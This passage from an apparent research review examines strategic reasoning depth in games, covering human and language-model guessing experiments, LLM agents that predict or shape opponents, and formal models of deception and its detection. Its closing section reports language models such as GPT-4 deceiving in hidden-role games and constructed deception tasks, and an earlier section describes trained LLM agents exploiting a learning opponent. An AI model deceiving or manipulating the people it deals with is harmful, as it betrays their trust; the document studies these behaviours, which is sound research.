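Another problem with the Alekseenko results is that the prompt also told the model it belonged to the same group as its opponents and had "the same skills, knowledge, level of intelligence, education". Low guesses against experts may therefore reflect a model acting as an expert. In some versions, the model clearly took on the role it was given. Against people with low scores on a test of careful thinking, Claude 3.5 Sonnet guessed 41.9 on average in the two-thirds game. That would be the right guess only if the others averaged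 about 63, which is higher than the average expected from random guesses. It began one explanation by saying that, as someone with a low score, it tended to go with its first instinct.

All five models did poorly in the two-player game, where 0 is always a best response. Their average guesses ranged from 21.3 to 44.7 against a first-year student, and from 10.3 to 45.5 against an audience member at an economics or psychology conference. People also did poorly in the original experiment by Grosskopf and Nagel, where only 10 percent of students and 37 percent of conference audience members chose 0.

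In one of these trials, GPT-4o explained how rational players would arrive at 0, pointed out that first-year students were unlikely to get there, and chose 22. This would have been good reasoning in a large group, but it is a mistake with two players, because the best choice doesn't depend on how deeply the student reasons. The instruction to play with a student's skills may have contributed to the mistake, and these are old models. In Kader and Lee's tests, the reasoning model o1-preview did much better at the two-player game.

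*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models against records of real people playing the two-thirds game on MobLab, a platform for economics games. The models received the group's average from each earlier round before they guessed. The best of the 20 models won 17 percent of sessions. How good this is depends on group size, since an average player wins about 6 percent of the time in a group of 18 and a third of the time in a group of three. Comparisons between models are easier to interpret, and they show that greater general ability did not bring better predictions of people in this test. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI did not train to reason at length, was one of the two best, while Claude Opus 5 won 16 percent of sessions and GPT-5.6 Sol won 10 percent.

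Huang and colleagues also gave the models only the rules, asked for a first-round guess, and measured how far the guesses were from the distribution of people's guesses. A model that always guesses 0 gets a score equal to the average human guess. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Terra both scored 35.5, close to the average guess of 36.7 in Nagel's groups, so they probably guessed 0 almost every time. Claude Opus 5 scored 19.1, so it can't have guessed 0 every time if the human average was anywhere near 35. Even among strong recent models, then, expectations about unnamed opponents seem to vary by developer.

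### What people expect of language models

People also guess lower, on average, when their opponents are language models. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes had 72 students play a three-person version of the two-thirds game for a prize of £3. Their average guess was 29 against two other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude. The share who chose 0 rose from 4.2 to 15.3 percent. Half of the students guessed lower against the language models, but more than a third guessed higher.

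The experimenters asked the eleven students who chose 0 against the language models why they did so. Six thought the models could reason their way to 0 or already knew the game. Four mentioned cooperation and thought the models would choose 0 so that everyone could share the prize. This reason is odd because the three players would split the prize equally whenever they all chose the same number, although 0 is the only such number that no player would want to move away from.

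The students always played against people first, so some of the drop may come from having had more time to think about the game. In one of the four sessions, the three-person game against people was also the first task. Without that session, the average difference shrinks to 4.1 points and is no longer statistically significant, although students still chose zero about three times as often against the language models.

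The students who chose 0 badly misjudged how deeply their opponents would reason. ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5, and Claude 2 had both answered 50. The students still won, because any whole number from 0 to 49 beats two guesses of 50.

The instructions had described the opponents as "advanced language models", and such wording may matter more than the fact that the opponents are machines. Ferraz and Houf (2026), in *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, had 1,395 people bid in live auctions where both bidders pay and only the higher one wins the prize. They varied what people were told about the opponent separately from who the opponent really was, and never lied to anyone. Mentioning an AI "trained to play optimally" as a possible opponent lowered the typical final price by 8.8 percent of the prize's value, while the plain description "an AI" had no detectable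 effect. This suggests that people react much more to a claim about how well a machine plays than to the word "AI", though the auction doesn't measure reasoning depth.

### From named opponents to real ones

Ferraz and Houf separate the description of the opponent from the actual opponent, which most of the language model experiments don't do. Kim's prompts, for example, name an opponent that doesn't exist. They show that a few words can move a model's answer from 20 to 0, so a shallow answer is little evidence of how deeply one of these models can reason. The jump to 0 is weaker evidence of deep reasoning, because 0 is a famous answer. A better test would name the opponent in an unfamiliar game, such as Zhang and Sarkar's ring.

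Kim also warns that the pattern may depend on the wording of the prompts, which told the models to think strategically and step by step. Alekseenko and colleagues add that their prompts didn't mention payoffs. An agent buying supplies for a company has a different task. It may know that the other agent is software but not which model it runs on, and it has to judge that agent from its messages and offers, some of which may be meant to mislead.

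*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) examines a simple case of learning about an opponent from its behaviour. A language model played repeated games of cooperation and defection against opponents that followed fixed rules, while the researchers tracked which opponent it believed it was facing. In most of the games, it chose the best action more often when that belief was correct. Against an opponent that always cooperates, it sometimes held the wrong belief in the early rounds and cooperated when defecting would have scored higher, but it had usually identified the opponent by rounds 11 to 20. Against an opponent that copies the other player's last move, its belief was wrong in almost half of the rounds. None of these opponents reasoned about the model, so judging how deeply another agent reasons is likely to be harder.

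## What a deeper reasoner can win from a shallower one

A seller's agent that expects every buyer to take 10 percent off the asking price can raise that price, and so profit from thinking one step further than the buyer. But the deeper of two reasoners doesn't necessarily win, even in a game as simple as rock-paper-scissors.

### One step ahead

In rock-paper-scissors, the winner gains 1, the loser loses 1, and a tie earns nothing. Suppose a level-0 player always shows rock. A level-1 player then shows paper to beat it, a level-2 player shows scissors to beat level 1, and a level-3 player shows rock again, so the choices repeat every three levels.

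| Player | Against level 0 (rock) | Against level 1 (paper) | Against level 2 (scissors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (paper) | wins | ties | loses |
| Level 2 (scissors) | loses | wins | ties |
| Level 3 (rock) | ties | loses | wins |
| Level 4 (paper) | wins | ties | loses |

A player gains an advantage by reasoning exactly one step further than her opponent. Level 2 beats level 1, but level 3 loses to level 1, and level 2 loses to a player who doesn't reason at all. A player who can reason through ten steps should therefore take only two against a level-1 opponent, and to do that she has to know the opponent's level.

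Capacity still matters, since a player who can't reason through three steps can't work out the reply to level 2. But in repeated play she may not need to. If she notices that her opponent keeps showing scissors, she can answer with rock without knowing why.

In the cognitive hierarchy, deep players have the knowledge they need because they correctly judge the mix of levels below them. With tau at 1.5, a level-2 player expects 40 percent rock and 60 percent paper. She plays paper, which she expects to earn 0.4 a round, compared with 0.2 for scissors. Every player from level 3 upwards plays scissors and earns about 0.36 a round against the whole population, so a level-10 player does no better than a level-3 player.

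### What equilibrium play guarantees

A shallow player can protect herself completely in this game by choosing each option with probability 1/3. She then wins, loses and ties equally often whatever her opponent shows, so she earns 0 on average. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, has a value. An equilibrium strategy guarantees a player at least her side of that value on average, however deeply her opponent reasons.

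Random play in rock-paper-scissors earns an average of 0 against any opponent, even one who always shows rock, against whom paper would earn 1 every round. *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2013) gives the example of rock-paper-scissors tournaments for computer programs, where random play gets only an average score because stronger programs win more against weak ones. The champion in 2000 looked for regularities in its opponents' choices and allowed for the possibility that they might be doing the same to it.

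An agent also has to be able to play the equilibrium strategy. Equilibrium in the 11–20 game requires randomizing, and the language models that kept making the same one or two requests there would not have had this protection in a zero-sum game.

In other games the guarantee fails, because an opponent's mistake can hurt both players. Against someone who always asks for 11 in the 11–20 game, the equilibrium mix earns only 16.75 on average, less than the 20 a player can secure by asking for it. The opponent gets only 11. The guarantee can also fail when a game has several equilibria, because the players may follow different ones. If Ann goes up, as in one equilibrium, and Bob goes right, as in the other, both get 0. With three or more players, the guarantee can fail even in a zero-sum game, since one player's mistake can benefit a second at the expense of a third.

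### Patterns in hide-and-seek

Hide-and-seek is zero-sum, so people could protect themselves by randomizing, but they don't. In the best-known version, one player hides a prize in one of four boxes in a row, labelled A, B, A and A, and the other opens one box. In equilibrium both choose each box a quarter of the time. Crawford and Iriberri (*Fatal Attraction*, 2007) analysed experiments in which about 37 percent of hiders and 46 percent of seekers chose the third box, the one that stands out least.

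Hiders and seekers are both exploitable. A seeker who always opens the third box finds the prize 37 percent of the time instead of 25. A hider who picks one of the other three boxes at random is caught 18 percent of the time.

Crawford and Iriberri explain the pattern with a level-k model whose level-0 players are drawn to the boxes that stand out, the B and the two ends. Level-1 hiders avoid those boxes, and deeper seekers look where they expect such hiders to go. This explanation is doubtful. Penczynski analysed players' arguments and found few who reasoned as deeply as the model requires. Wolff (2017), in *On the Salience-Based Level-k Model*, used four measures of what stands out to people and found that the model did not explain behaviour with any of them. But someone can exploit the pattern without resolving this dispute, just by counting how often people choose each box.

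### Falling returns to depth

If an agent can learn how its opponent plays, extra depth might be more reliably useful than it was in the table above. De Weerd and colleagues tested this by simulation. Their zero-order agents expect the opponent to repeat past choices, and pick the best reply. A first-order agent also considers what a zero-order opponent would do, and so on up to the fourth order. (Order n corresponds to level n + 1, if a level-0 player repeats past choices.) Each agent tracks how well the different orders have predicted the opponent, and can fall back on a lower one to avoid thinking too far ahead. Agents did about as well against opponents several orders below them as against opponents one order below.

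In 20-round matches of rock-paper-scissors, first-order agents beat zero-order agents unless the first-order agents learned very slowly. Second-order agents beat first-order ones by a slightly smaller margin. Third-order agents had only a small edge over second-order ones. Fourth-order agents had no edge over third-order ones, so the winner of those matches was usually whichever agent learned faster. A version with five options gave much the same result, although De Weerd and colleagues had suspected that three options were too few to reward deep reasoning. A bidding game in which players have to plan several rounds ahead also gave much the same result.

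A plausible reason why confusing an opponent is less profitable than predicting one is that an outclassed opponent becomes erratic. When a second-order agent meets a third-order one, both start with simple predictions and move to deeper ones as these stop working. Once the third-order agent reasons more deeply than the second-order agent can, all her predictions are wrong. She loses confidence in them and goes back to simple play, where she starts to predict him correctly again and moves back up. Because she keeps changing her strategy, he can't settle on a way to exploit her. This depends on how the simulation makes agents lose confidence, so it may not apply to every kind of agent.

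In rock-paper-scissors, agents seemed to gain more from remembering an opponent's past moves than from modelling her reasoning, but in the bidding game, modelling her reasoning brought benefits that memory alone did not.

Evolutionary models ask whether deeper reasoners would eventually replace shallower ones. Mohlin (2009), in *Evolution of Theories of Mind in Strategic Interactions*, studies a large population in which each level's share grows when it earns more than average. The outcome depends on the game:

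- In the stag hunt, where all levels above 0 choose alike, being deeper brings no advantage.
- In games where each player does best by doing the opposite of the other, different levels coexist, and no population made up of a single level is stable.
- In the traveller's dilemma, one of the highest levels takes over.

In the traveller's dilemma, two people each claim an amount of money. Both receive the lower of the two claims, but the lower claimant also gets a bonus and the higher claimant pays a penalty of the same size. Each person gains by slightly undercutting the other, so the only equilibrium is for both to claim the lowest possible amount.

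Even there, shallow players can survive if other players can see their depth. Mohlin considers a case in which deeper players recognize shallower ones, while players of equal depth recognize each other and play the equilibrium. Suppose claims run from 80 to 200 and the bonus is 5. A level-1 player, who expects random claims, asks for about 190. A deeper player who recognizes her asks for 189 and gets 194, while the level-1 player gets 184. But when two deep players meet, they get 80 each. A shallow newcomer in a population of deep reasoners therefore earns less than each opponent she meets, but more than those opponents earn from each other.

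A later version of this work, *Evolution of Theories of Mind* (Mohlin, 2010), finds that players who reason at low levels can also survive alongside those who reason at high levels in the level-k model and when players respond to the average of past play. These results don't assume any penalty for deeper reasoning, and such a penalty would help shallow players further.

Mohlin also describes an older model by Stahl (1993), in which level-0 players are each born with a fixed strategy. A player born with the right one earns as much as a player who works it out. Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *Theory of Mind*, also explain limited depth without assuming that deeper reasoning takes more effort. In their simulations, deep agents can't fully exploit shallow ones because they first have to learn whom they are facing, and cooperation favours shallower agents. Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues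 (2024), in *Evolution of a Theory of Mind*, found that limited reasoning evolves in a game where players take turns choosing whether to end the game or continue for larger gains, provided that players sometimes make reasoning errors.

### Prompting a language model to think further

Several research groups have built language model agents that try to predict their opponents, and most of these agents win more than plain models do. They might win more because they reason through more steps, predict more accurately at the same depth, or make fewer mistakes in the game itself.

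Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *K-Level Reasoning*, tested depth most directly. They had GPT-4 play a guessing game for five players in which the target is 0.8 times the average. At K = 2, the program first asks the model, in a separate session for each opponent, what that opponent will choose given its past choices. It then gives these predictions to the model that has to decide. At K = 3, the predicted opponents make predictions too. (K = 1 involves no prediction, so K is one higher than the level. The first guesses fit this, averaging 38.4 at K = 2 and 32.8 at K = 3, close to one and two steps from 50.)

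| Player | Rounds won against four plain GPT-4s | Rounds won against four K = 2 players |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-4 | 43% | 4% |
| K = 2 | 82% | 52% |
| K = 3 | 77% | 60% |

(Players who tie evidently all count as winners, or five identical players could not each win around half the time.)

The extra step at K = 3 helped against K = 2 and hurt against plain GPT-4, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the benefit depends on depth relative to the opponent. Rock-paper-scissors gives reason to expect this, but the evidence here is weak because each figure comes from about 100 rounds, and chance could easily produce differences of 5 and 8 points. The clearest sign of a benefit from the extra step comes from an auction in which players bid for water to stay alive for up to ten rounds. Against K = 2 opponents, K = 3 players survived 8.3 rounds on average and K = 2 players survived 6.8. Against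 plain GPT-4, both averaged 9.4.

The jump from 43 to 82 percent is much too large to be chance, but depth explains only part of it. Zhang and colleagues also tested a prompt that told the model to predict its opponents' choices and then make its own in the same session. This is also one step of reasoning, but it won only 61 percent of rounds against plain GPT-4. K = 2 predicted more accurately from the first round, so much of its advantage probably came from better prediction at the same depth.

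*HARBOR* (2025), a study of auctions between agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reports that an agent which predicted how its rivals saw it (roughly level 2) did not always make more profit. In that test the rivals could also infer each other's traits and adapt, which made bidding more aggressive. Because this changed along with the agent's depth, the study can't settle whether extra depth alone raises profit.

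### Better prediction without more steps

*SOM* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) improved prediction without adding a fixed number of steps. After each round, a GPT-4o agent writes down why the opponent might have acted as it did. The program turns these explanations into a diagram of what influences the opponent. The agent then works through the diagram to predict the next move, using its past successes against that opponent as examples. In the same guessing game, SOM won an average of 53 percent of rounds across seven kinds of opponent, versus 45 percent for K-Level Reasoning. It was no better against plain models (80 percent versus 84), but clearly better against a mixed group of opponents (64 percent versus 42).

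Cao and colleagues then added the parts of the system one at a time.

| Version | Prediction error | Rounds won |
|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 43.0% | 4% |
| With a simple diagram | 30.4% | 19% |
| With intermediate factors in the diagram | 27.1% | 51% |
| With unreliable factors removed | 26.9% | 54% |
| With past successes as examples | 25.3% | 61% |

More accurate versions won more, but their wins did not rise in proportion to their accuracy. The biggest gain in wins came from adding the intermediate factors, which reduced the error by only about 3 points. These factors can include what the opponent believes, so adding them may have increased the depth of reasoning as well as the accuracy.

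Another test separates knowledge of the opponent from the agent's own ability. Cao and colleagues took the diagram and examples that GPT-4o had built up against one opponent and gave them to Llama 3 8B, a much weaker model, which then played the same opponent. It won 31 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent when it reasoned step by step without them. Good information about a particular opponent can evidently help a weak reasoner do far better.

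### Better play

*Strat-Reasoner* (He, Lai and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model, Qwen3-4B, to reason recursively. Before each move, the model writes its guess at what the opponent intended last turn and what the opponent expects it to do now, then its own plan and its prediction of the opponent's next move. Training rewards it for game results and for how closely its guesses match the opponent's actual intentions, expectations and moves.

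In Kuhn poker, a tiny version of poker, the trained model's score rose from about 70 to 94 when it moved first and 90 when it moved second, on a scale adjusted to make games comparable. The opponent was a program playing an equilibrium strategy. No player can earn more than the value of the game against such an opponent, so the improvement must have come from the model making fewer mistakes. Tic-tac-toe is also a poor test of exploitation, because either player can force a draw. In that game, the model's score rose from 65 to 91 when it moved first against a weak search program, but only from 69 to 73 when it moved second against a stronger one. A rival system of the same size, trained by self-play, scored 81 in the latter case.

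The recursive format has the model write out nested beliefs. He and colleagues tested the format's own contribution only in MiniHanabi, a cooperative card game. With the format but without the rewards for accurate reasoning, the model did no better than the baseline, so it had to learn to get the beliefs right, not just write them out.

*SAGE* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model an equilibrium strategy as a starting point, an estimate of the opponent's style, and suggestions drawn from earlier games. It uses no explicit recursive reasoning. The table shows average winnings per game against six styles of opponent in Leduc Hold'em (a small poker game), Liar's Dice and Goofspiel, where players bid cards for prizes.

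| Agent | Leduc Hold'em | Liar's Dice | Goofspiel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain language model | 0.78 | 0.22 | 1.44 |
| Equilibrium program alone | 0.91 | 0.37 | 1.08 |
| Language model with equilibrium advice | 0.95 | 0.39 | 1.41 |
| Language model with opponent estimates | 0.93 | 0.20 | 2.05 |
| SAGE | 1.14 | 0.49 | 2.74 |

In Goofspiel, the equilibrium program's safe play won less than half as much as SAGE. Removing SAGE's opponent estimates hurt its results in that game more than removing any other part tested, while in the other two games, removing the equilibrium advice hurt most. Both better play and better prediction therefore contributed to SAGE's results. Writing more about the opponent was no substitute for either. In Liar's Dice, Suspicion-Agent wrote about 40 times as much as SAGE about what its opponent was thinking, but won less than half as much.

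An agent that tries to exploit others can become exploitable itself. In Leduc Hold'em, SAGE lost 2.97 per game to the same language model given only equilibrium advice, perhaps because SAGE had moved away from the safe strategy to look for a weakness. But each match lasted only 60 games, so luck affects the results. For example, SAGE won 0.50 per game against the equilibrium program, which nobody can beat by more than about 0.01 per game in the long run.

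### Exploiting how an opponent learns

An agent can also profit by influencing what its opponent learns. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained pairs of small Gemma 2 models on repeated games. One agent, an ordinary learner, updates its parameters after every 20 rounds to earn more, treating the other player as a fixed part of the environment. The other, the shaper, updates only after 100 rounds and sees a running count of past outcomes, so training can reward it for choices that pay off only after the opponent has changed.

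| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Learner facing the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The shaper started by cooperating often, then cut back sharply and held steady at a level that kept the learner cooperating. It then slowly cooperated less until it was defecting almost every time. The learner could have secured at least 1 per round by always defecting. In matching pennies, it could have secured an average of 0 by tossing a coin.

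Both agents answered with a single word or letter, without writing out any reasoning. The shaper's advantage came from training over a longer horizon, and nothing suggests that it reasoned through more steps of what the learner expected. Garcia Segura and colleagues also gave an ordinary learner a summary of the current 20 rounds, but the extra information alone did not produce the effect. The method also needs an opponent that keeps learning from the interaction, so a model with fixed parameters isn't vulnerable in the same way.

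This kind of influence can benefit the opponent too. In the stag hunt, two ordinary learners earned 1.30 each on average because they usually chose the safer option with the lower reward. When a shaper played with an ordinary learner, both earned 3.96.

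## How deception works across unequal depths, and how it can be detected

An agent can profit by changing how an opponent learns or what the opponent believes. Deception here means deliberately causing a false belief in order to gain from it. It differs from lying, which means saying something the speaker thinks is false. A lie deceives nobody if nobody believes it, and a poker player with a strong hand can deceive without speaking by hesitating before she bets.

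*ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) turns the definition into four conditions. Deceiving must serve the deceiver at least as well as any other plan. For part of the interaction, the victim must find a false account of the deceiver at least as likely as the true one. The victim must do worse because of this belief. The deceiver must also reason more deeply than the victim, so that the victim can't recognize the plan.

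The last condition makes depth part of the definition of deception, so their model can't be evidence that deception requires depth. In nature, deception often doesn't require it. Alon and colleagues mention a parasite that passes for an ant and steals food from the colony, and the parasite presumably has no idea what the guards believe. An agent that has learned from experience that a certain bluff works could also use it without modelling its victim's beliefs. Depth matters when an agent has to invent a deception, because it must then predict what the victim will conclude.

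| Level | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Reacts to the other's words or actions by a fixed rule |
| 1 | Treats them as honest evidence of what the other wants or plans |
| 2 | Chooses its own words or actions to mislead a level-1 observer |
| 3 | Discounts evidence that a level-2 agent would fake |
| 4 | Looks for deceptions that a level-3 observer would still believe |

### Lying about an attack

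In 1944 the Allies led the Germans to expect a landing at Calais and then landed in Normandy. Crawford (2003) begins with this example in *Lying for Strategic Advantage* to explain how a message can mislead an enemy even when sending it has no direct effect on payoffs. The slides *Outguessing and Deception in Novel Strategic Situations* use the same example and give the Allies these payoffs, with the Germans receiving the negative of each.

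| | Germans defend Calais | Germans defend Normandy |
|---|---|---|
| Allies attack Calais | −1 | 2 |
| Allies attack Normandy | 1 | −1 |

Calais is closer to England, so the Allies gain more from attacking it when it is undefended. In equilibrium, the Germans defend Calais 60 percent of the time and the Allies attack it 40 percent of the time, which gives the Allies an average payoff of 0.2.

If the Allies could announce a target first, the announcement would be worthless between fully rational players. If announcing Calais made the Germans defend it more than 60 percent of the time, the Allies would announce Calais and attack Normandy. The Germans would expect this and do better by ignoring the announcement. Because one side's gain is the other's loss, the Germans never have a reason to react in a way that helps the Allies.

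A lie can succeed if some German commanders believe it. Suppose a known share are naive and defend whatever place the Allies name, while the rest are rational. With these payoffs, the Allies gain from lying only if more than 40 percent are naive. Below that, the rational commanders can compensate by defending Calais more often when the Allies announce Normandy, so that the Germans as a group still defend Calais 60 percent of the time. The Allies then earn 0.2 whatever they announce, and even the naive commanders lose no more than 0.2 on average. If half are naive, the rational commanders can't compensate even by always defending Calais. The Allies announce Normandy, attack Calais, and earn 2 against the naive half and −1 against the others, for an average of 0.5.

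The real Allies told the opposite lie, pretending they would attack Calais and then landing in Normandy. This choice makes sense if wary commanders would defend Calais whatever they heard, because leaving it open is the worse mistake. The lie then gives the Allies a payoff of 1 against both wary and naive commanders, and the reverse lie does better only if more than two thirds are naive. But the wary commanders must also think they probably face a less cunning enemy, because anyone who expected this plan would defend Normandy. In some of the main cases of Crawford's model, rational players exploit less rational ones and nobody fools the rational players.

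### Pretending to like apples

Actions can mislead, just as messages can. In *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023) simulate a buyer who walks to either an apple or an orange and eats it while a seller watches. The seller then sets prices for one more of each, and the buyer buys one. The buyer's values for the two fruits add up to 10, as do the two walking distances and the two prices.

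A level-0 buyer picks the fruit with the higher value after subtracting the number of steps to reach it. If it walks 8 steps to an apple when an orange is 2 steps away, the apple must be worth at least 8 to it, so a level-1 seller charges just under 8.

Suppose instead that the apple is 1 step away and worth 0.5, while the orange is 9 steps away and worth 9.5. An honest buyer walks to the orange and gains 0.5, which reveals that it values oranges at 9 or more. The seller charges 9, so the buyer gains only another 0.5. A level-2 buyer eats the apple at a loss of 0.5. The seller now knows only that the apple seems to be worth more than 1, and charges about 5 for each fruit. The buyer pays 5 for the orange, gains 4.5, and finishes with 4 where the honest buyer had 1. (These sums leave out the random element in the simulated buyers' choices.)

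A level-3 seller knows that a level-2 buyer would take a nearby apple whether or not it liked apples, so it ignores that choice. It still treats a long walk to an apple as strong evidence that the buyer likes apples. A level-4 buyer can therefore deceive the seller only in minor ways, mostly when the two fruits are about equally far away. The gains from extra depth shrink here much as they did in the rock-paper-scissors simulations.

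The buyers only maximise their own reward, and nobody programmed them to deceive. Alon and colleagues stress that reasoning about the seller leads the buyers to deceive only because their interests conflict with the seller's.

### Passing as a random player

In *ℵ-IPOMDP*, the deception unfolds over a repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender receives 1 unit and offers the receiver a share of it, in steps of 0.1. If the receiver accepts, they split the unit that way. If the receiver rejects, neither gets anything. (Alon and colleagues number depths from −1, so their depth 0 is level 1 here, and their depth 1 is level 2.)

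The receiver is at level 1 and knows of three kinds of level-0 sender. One makes offers at random. The other two are selfish and want to keep at least 0.1 or at least 0.5 of each unit. Selfish senders open with an offer close to 0, go up after a rejection and go down after an acceptance. The receiver's best strategy depends on which kind it faces. Rejecting a selfish sender's offers drives them up, but a random sender doesn't respond to anything, so the receiver should accept whatever it gets. (Alon and colleagues count the strategic rejections as deception too. This stretches the word, since a level-0 sender has no beliefs to falsify.)

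After every offer, the receiver updates its beliefs:

P(type | all offers) ∝ P(latest offer | type, receiver's last response) × P(type | earlier offers),

where ∝ means that it rescales the results to add up to 1. There are eleven possible offers, so a random sender makes each with a probability of about 9 percent. Suppose each selfish type would open as high as 0.4 only 1 percent of the time. A receiver that started with equal probabilities for the three types now puts 82 percent on the random one.

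A level-2 sender can predict this. It opens with a fairly high offer, which convinces the receiver that the sender is random, and then cuts its offers sharply. In the simulations, the receiver believed for all 12 rounds that it faced a random sender and kept accepting. The low offers did not change this belief, because a random sender is exactly as likely to produce that sequence as any other.

The deception shows up in the receiver's earnings:

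gap = reward received − Σ P(type) × reward expected from that type.

A receiver that is certain the sender is random expects 0.5 per round. If it gets 0.1, the gap is −0.4. On average, a deceptive sender that wanted at least 0.1 for itself kept 40 percent more than the receiver expected, and one that wanted at least 0.5 kept 70 percent more.

A random sender would make eleven offers in a row of 0.1 or less about once in 140 million games, so the receiver has overwhelming evidence that something is wrong. But the types it can consider don't include a sender pretending to be random.

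### An alarm for the shallower player

The remedy that Alon and colleagues propose uses this neglected evidence. After each round, the receiver puts every type it knows through two tests:

1. It simulates 200 sequences of offers from that type and compresses them, along with the real sequence, using the file compression program gzip. Repetitive sequences compress well. The type fails if the real sequence compresses unusually well or unusually badly compared with the simulated ones.
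2. It simulates how much it would have earned from that type so far. The type fails if the real total is unusually low or unusually high.

For the rest of the game, the receiver rules out any type that fails either test. When no type is left, it concludes that it faces an opponent it cannot model and rejects every further offer, without having to work out what the opponent is doing. This costs both players money. The threat of it can restrain the sender only because the sender's greater depth lets it foresee the rejections.

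Each test has a strictness setting. At 0.1, a type passes the reward test if the real total lies between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the simulated totals. At 0.3, the total must lie between the 30th and 70th. With the first test at 0.1 and the second at 0.3, the alarm reduced the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's by more than 40 percent.

The alarm could improve the ratio without raising the receiver's earnings. Without the alarm, the receiver earned about 0.1 a round from a deceptive sender. Against the sender that aimed for at least 0.1 for itself, most settings raised this amount and the best doubled it, though some cut it by more than half. Against the sender that aimed for at least 0.5, the receiver earned less than 0.1 a round unless both tests were set at 0.1. At the other settings, the alarm went off early and stopped the money for both players, so some of the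 added fairness came from both earning less.

False alarms are a serious problem. At a setting of 0.3, a truly random sender has about a 60 percent chance of failing the reward test in any one round, and the receiver repeats the test every round. With both settings at 0.1, the probability of a false alarm stayed below one half, but with strict settings it came close to 1. Even loose settings reduced what the receiver earned from a random sender from 0.5 to about 0.4 a round. This loss of about 0.1 is as large as the alarm's best gain against a deceiver, so the alarm could raise a receiver's overall earnings only if the receiver meets at least as many deceivers as random senders. Alon and colleagues themselves call the mechanism overly aggressive.

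They also assume that the deceptive sender knows exactly how the alarm works, so it simulates the tests before each offer. It still pretends to be random, but it varies its offers so that they don't compress too well, and pays enough to keep the receiver's total within bounds. When no offer that would pass the tests is worth making, it lets the alarm go off. The alarm makes its deception more elaborate but less profitable, because imitating a random sender well means making some generous offers.

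The same approach works more cleanly in their second game, which is zero-sum. One of two payoff tables applies for all 12 rounds, and neither player sees any payoffs until the end. The row player may know which table applies, but the column player does not. The numbers in the tables are the row player's gains and the column player's losses.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table 1, top row | 4 | 0 | 2 |
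| Table 1, bottom row | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Table 2, top row | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Table 2, bottom row | 0 | 4 | 2 |

A level-0 row player expects the column player to choose at random, so it plays top in table 1 and bottom in table 2. A level-1 column player works out from that move which table applies and picks the column where it loses nothing, which is middle in table 1 and left in table 2. A level-2 row player in table 1 therefore opens with bottom. The column player concludes that table 2 applies, picks left and loses 4. The average gap between the two players was 7 points.

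A level-3 column player recognizes the bluff and picks right, which wins it 2 each time the row player chooses bottom. The row player, previously the deceiver, is now the victim. Without an alarm, it dismisses the column player's choices as noise. With the alarm, it notices that no level-1 player would keep choosing right, and switches to top, the row with the better worst case. The column player then moves to middle, and both get 0. In a zero-sum game, a safe strategy protects the victim directly, so the victim doesn't have to hurt itself to deter the deceiver.

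### Suspicion without cause

Another possible defence is to give the receiver more depth instead of an alarm. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) tested this in the ultimatum game. A level-3 receiver did well against a level-2 sender. It recognised the sender's pretence and got better offers by pretending that its own minimum was higher than it really was.

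The level-3 receiver did worse against simpler opponents. Because it expected deceivers to imitate random senders, it took five rounds on average to recognise a truly random sender, compared with two for a level-1 receiver. This delay reduced its payoff only slightly, but its mistake about selfish level-0 senders reduced it a lot. It expected any sender with a purpose to be a level-2 deceiver, which would open fairly high. When a selfish sender opened near 0, the receiver therefore concluded that the sender was random and accepted most of its poor offers. Rejecting those offers would have led the sender to raise them, as the level-1 receiver found. Because the level-3 receiver rarely rejected anything, it never saw the evidence that would have corrected its belief.

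Alon and colleagues suggest that paranoia could arise in this way, from too much reasoning about other minds rather than too little. Their study simulates agents and includes no patients, so it offers only a possible mechanism. The error comes more from the level-k assumption that everyone else reasons exactly one level below the player than from depth. A level-3 player in the cognitive hierarchy model would still consider simple senders, and *ℵ-IPOMDP* proposes widening the range of opponents an agent considers in the same way.

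Unclear behaviour made the level-3 receiver suspect a trick only when it thought the sender chose its offers precisely. When the simulated agents' choices were much noisier, the receiver mistook a random sender for a harmless level-2 sender that made many errors.

### Language models that deceive in games

The simulated deceivers calculate their victims' beliefs explicitly, so their depth is known. A language model's depth is much harder to establish, because its training data may contain many descriptions of the same trick, which it could reproduce without modelling the victim's beliefs.

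*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review, argues that deceiving someone requires representing the false belief the victim is meant to hold. It cites Hagendorff (2024), who found that GPT-4 could carry out deceptions that an older GPT-3 model failed at even in simple scenarios. The review leaves open whether the improvement came from size, from memorising more text or from newer training methods. Only an improvement from size would suggest better reasoning, and even that is uncertain.

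Researchers have also studied deception in games where some players have secret roles. In Hoodwinked, "killers" run by GPT-4 avoided suspicion more often than those run by smaller models. In Werewolf, players try to identify the few among them who are secretly werewolves. A system built by Xu and colleagues (2024) won as often as people did in the werewolf role, against a mix of people and AI agents. That system combined GPT-4 with a separate policy for choosing actions based on rewards, so its results don't show how well the language model could plan alone. Winning also depends on how well the other players detect lies. *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026), a study of language models in the hidden-role game Avalon, points out that researchers know every player's role in such games, so they can directly measure how accurately players detect deceivers.

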